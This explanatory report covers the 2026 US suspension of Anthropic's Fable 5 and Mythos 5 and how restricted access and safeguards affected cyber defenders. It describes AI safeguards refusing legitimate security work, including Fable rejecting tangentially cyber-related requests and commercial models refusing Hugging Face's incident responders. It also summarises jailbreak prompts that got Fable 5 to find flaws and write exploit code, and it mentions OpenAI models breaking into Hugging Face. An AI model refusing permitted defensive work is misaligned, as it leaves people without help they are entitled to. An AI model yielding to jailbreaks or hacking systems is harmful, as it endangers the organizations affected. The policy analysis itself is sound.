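For a few weeks in June 2026, even the defenders chosen for access lost it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that the US government had apparently never before forced a commercial AI product offline.

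Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks, and that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

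Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and that the flaws were minor, already known, and ones other public models could find. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if every developer had to meet this standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

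Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's small, cheap model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. If the result is right, the suspension kept nothing from an attacker who had planned to use Amazon's technique on Fable 5. The tests don't resolve the suspicion about Mythos 5.

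The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Semafor, cited by Engadget, reported that there were more than 100, including large corporations and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier and, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, offered the government more early access to future models.

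On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, at home and abroad. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and according to an update that day, access to both models was back.

| Users | Model they lost | Access returned | What they could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5 | July 1 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, open-weight models |
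| Over 100 US institutions | Mythos 5 | From June 26 | The same, and possibly Mythos Preview |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | After June 30 | The same, and possibly Mythos Preview |

Mythos Preview belongs in the table because Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models. Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for two months and had only three days to move to its successor, Mythos 5. If Anthropic kept Mythos Preview running for them, they lost very little, because Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable or somewhat stronger. Defenders approved by OpenAI also had GPT-5.5-Cyber.

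The suspension is a poor test of what restriction does to defenders. It lasted 19 days for the public and about two weeks for the favoured American institutions. Few users could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. Defenders also gained a new open-weight substitute, GLM-5.2, on the fourth day of the suspension. Open-source maintainers already had well over a thousand unresolved reports from Anthropic, so a short break in new findings could hardly have slowed their repairs.

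Break-in statistics wouldn't show the suspension's effect either. A firm that failed to find a flaw in June might be broken into because of it in September or never, and by September attackers had better tools too. If the suspension had lasted six months, with no comparable model on the market, its effect might have shown up in the figures.

The ban's clearer effect was on planning. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for internal tools that called the banned models automatically, since those could fail even if nobody had chosen to use Fable 5. Aspen Digital, the technology arm of the Aspen Institute think tank, argues that organizations now have to plan for losing their best model, whether a government or a supplier takes it away. Keeping a second model ready takes money and staff time even in years when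 no model is withdrawn, so most firms with one overworked administrator won't do it.

### Who gets in

The vetted programmes have grown quickly, though their sizes are hard to compare.

| Date in 2026 | Programme | Size |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Project Glasswing | About 50 organizations |
| April 14 | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
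| June 2 | Project Glasswing | About 200 organizations |
| October 6 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, with Mythos models | Open to applications from organizations and individuals |

OpenAI's figures are for a planned expansion and count individuals and teams, while Anthropic counted organizations, some with thousands of engineers. If 200,000 organizations need tools like Mythos, a number at the low end of Anthropic's estimate, Glasswing reached one in a thousand of them in June.

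In the spring, volunteer maintainers had a strong claim to access but no obvious way to get it unless one of the open-source foundations in Glasswing helped them. They could have used a model's help to check the reports they were already getting. Jaya Baloo told Help Net Security that curl's maintainer was taking a month off from that work.

The October programme improved defenders' access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. An individual with a paid subscription and a government-issued photo ID can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins, and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But the programme came almost exactly six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about as long as open-weight models usually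 take to catch up.

Small firms face more obstacles in the higher tiers. Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, is open only to organizations, so even a good tester who works alone can't qualify. Applicants must carry out background checks and use devices they control. A small testing company without an accreditation or a credited discovery needs at least two testers with recognized certificates, a business registration at least a year old, and proof of recent work. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews.

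There is a reason for these conditions, since a stolen login for this tier would be valuable to a criminal. But the firms with the weakest security are the least able to meet the conditions, and some of those firms most need a good tester. They can hire a tester that has already qualified, provided Anthropic has separately approved the tester's work for clients.

Defenders outside the United States depend on the US government as well as Anthropic for access. In June, American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners were still waiting. Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier, Specialized Access, with the US government. That tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, which other countries also have. Ee and Kraprayoon note that OpenAI has proposed extending its own programme to allied democracies over time. An agency in Europe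 or Asia might reasonably hesitate to build its defences around a tool that a foreign government can switch off.

### Results without the model

Some outsiders can get a model's findings without being able to instruct it, as Claude Security's customers have done with Mythos 5 since August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who can talk to the model directly can try to steer it towards an attack, while one who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches has much less opportunity to misuse it. Security companies are building similar products, in which Mythos does one defined job in the background.

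Scanning a company's source code and supplying patches is the most promising way to help excluded defenders, because it covers the company's own code, which no outside software maker can repair. But a scan of source code won't reveal that an employee reused a password. A customer could also submit somebody else's open-source code to find its flaws, although it would still have to write the exploit. And the company has to review each patch before installing it.

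Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in model credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. The credits cover searches and suggested patches, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing them.

Baloo thinks restriction widens the gap between rich and poor defenders. She argues that large companies can make up for a missing tool with more staff, whereas small public bodies are short of staff and could have used the tool to compensate. The tool does have that potential, but access is often not the main obstacle for the smallest organizations. Aspen Digital observes that many defenders have no experience of researching vulnerabilities and so can't judge a model's output. It wants the US government to provide training and worked examples along with the tools, because findings that nobody can check are mostly useless.

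### When safeguards block honest work

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all uses of the model. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers triggered in every one of them, the average could still be below 5%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the figure about how often the classifiers interrupted security teams.

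Security researchers complained at once about Fable's safeguards. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security veteran Matt Suiche says that asking for secure code is enough to trigger the safeguards, because the model treats a request for good programming as security work. A safeguard that discourages people from asking for secure code is counterproductive. These are anecdotes from experts in offensive security, who make unusual requests, and they don't establish how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

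Much of the blocking was deliberate. Anthropic sorts security requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones, and its classifiers block both the harmful and the ambiguous ones. Searching code for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous, because both a defender and an attacker might ask for it. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. More accurate classifiers could stop interrupting someone who wants secure code, but a company searching its own programs for flaws would still be blocked unless Anthropic changed the policy.

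The June suspension made this worse for a while. The classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, ordinary programmers had more harmless requests flagged in order to block something that a far weaker model would do anyway.

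A blocked Fable user still got an answer from Opus 4.8, so the loss was the difference between the two models, plus the interruption. For someone checking a small web application, that difference may be slight.

### The Hugging Face responders

The best-documented case of safeguards obstructing a defender comes from the July break-in. The intruders took thousands of actions over several days. To find out what they had touched, Hugging Face's team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

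Hugging Face first tried leading models through their makers' commercial services. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the services refused. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Its account doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

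The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also meant the team didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time the team had lost to the refusals.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two men who drew broad conclusions from this. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business is built on open models, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack, and that open models are the fastest way to equip everyone. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue.

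Sacks is right about log analysis. The attack had already happened, and explaining the commands in a log tells a criminal little he doesn't already know. His argument doesn't extend to writing new exploits, at which GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models. A developer could let its model analyze logs but not write exploits. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

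OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted programme only after OpenAI's own models had broken in. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had ever applied. Under Anthropic's October rules, Defense Access covers incident response, though approved users may still meet some refusals. Even a two-day review is too slow for a team that applies after finding an intruder, so defenders have to get approval in advance. Hugging Face similarly advises companies to have an open model tested and ready.

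Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope. It knew GLM-5.2, had the hardware to run it, and employed people who could set up AI agents during an emergency. A hospital in the same position might have had no substitute that day.

### How much the substitutes recover

Critics of restriction say that attackers can use slightly older or open models. Defenders without access to the restricted models can use these too, and for some jobs they lose hardly anything by doing so.

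Checking for exposed servers and bad settings is the easiest work to do without restricted models. Aspen Digital reports that the UK's AI Security Institute used AI agents to confirm configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems at fairly low cost. The institute used leading models, but by August criminals were finding similar mistakes with cheap Chinese ones. A company can run the same search on its own systems with those cheap models, and it already has a list of its machines, which criminals have to discover.

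It is harder to judge how much companies lose when they can't use a restricted model to find flaws in their own programs. Niels Provos, a security engineer, reproduced some of Mythos's findings with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 by building a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Reproducing a known finding is easier than making a new one, because the researcher knows there is something to find. The penetration-testing company XBOW judged that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if its makers had released it half a year earlier. But Mozilla fixed about ten times as many Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. Few companies have a program as large as a browser, so most would probably lose less than Mozilla would have, though a big bank might not.

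Suppose Mythos would find 100 flaws in a firm's own software and an older model would find 60 of them. A firm with only the older model leaves the other 40 open. Criminals with the same older model will probably miss most of those 40 too, especially since they usually lack the source code. A state with a model as good as Mythos might find them. Restriction therefore leaves the firm more exposed mainly to states, until it gets a comparable model. An immediate release without safeguards would have let the firm start fixing all 100 flaws, but criminals could have started looking for them the same day.

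Substitute models are worst at proving that a flaw is exploitable, as Kimi K3's results showed. Penetration testers need this ability daily. A company repairing its own code can often manage without it, because a crash is reason enough to fix the code. A working exploit would still help the company decide which fixes to make first.

Older closed models can have the advantage of fewer safeguards. Anthropic noted in June that Opus 4.6 had none that blocked cyber requests, so an outsider might have got further with it on some security work than with the much stronger Fable 5.

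The best-performing open models are mostly Chinese. Aspen Digital mentions worries about tampering, censorship and espionage, and some public bodies won't use such models for those reasons. Running one on the company's own computers, as Hugging Face did, keeps the data in-house but doesn't rule out a hidden fault in the model. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models in July, and the Chinese government later proposed export limits of its own. Either measure could remove the substitute that the critics' reply relies on, and it would affect law-abiding defenders first. Cisco has released small open-weight models for verified defenders, but they have the narrower job of searching a company's code for flaws.

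The organizations that lose most are probably medium-sized ones that write much of their own software and have reason to fear a foreign state. A regional bank or defence supplier may have skilled staff who could have used Mythos from the first day, and no vendor will fix its in-house software. A dental practice that buys all its software loses much less from exclusion, even though its security is far worse.
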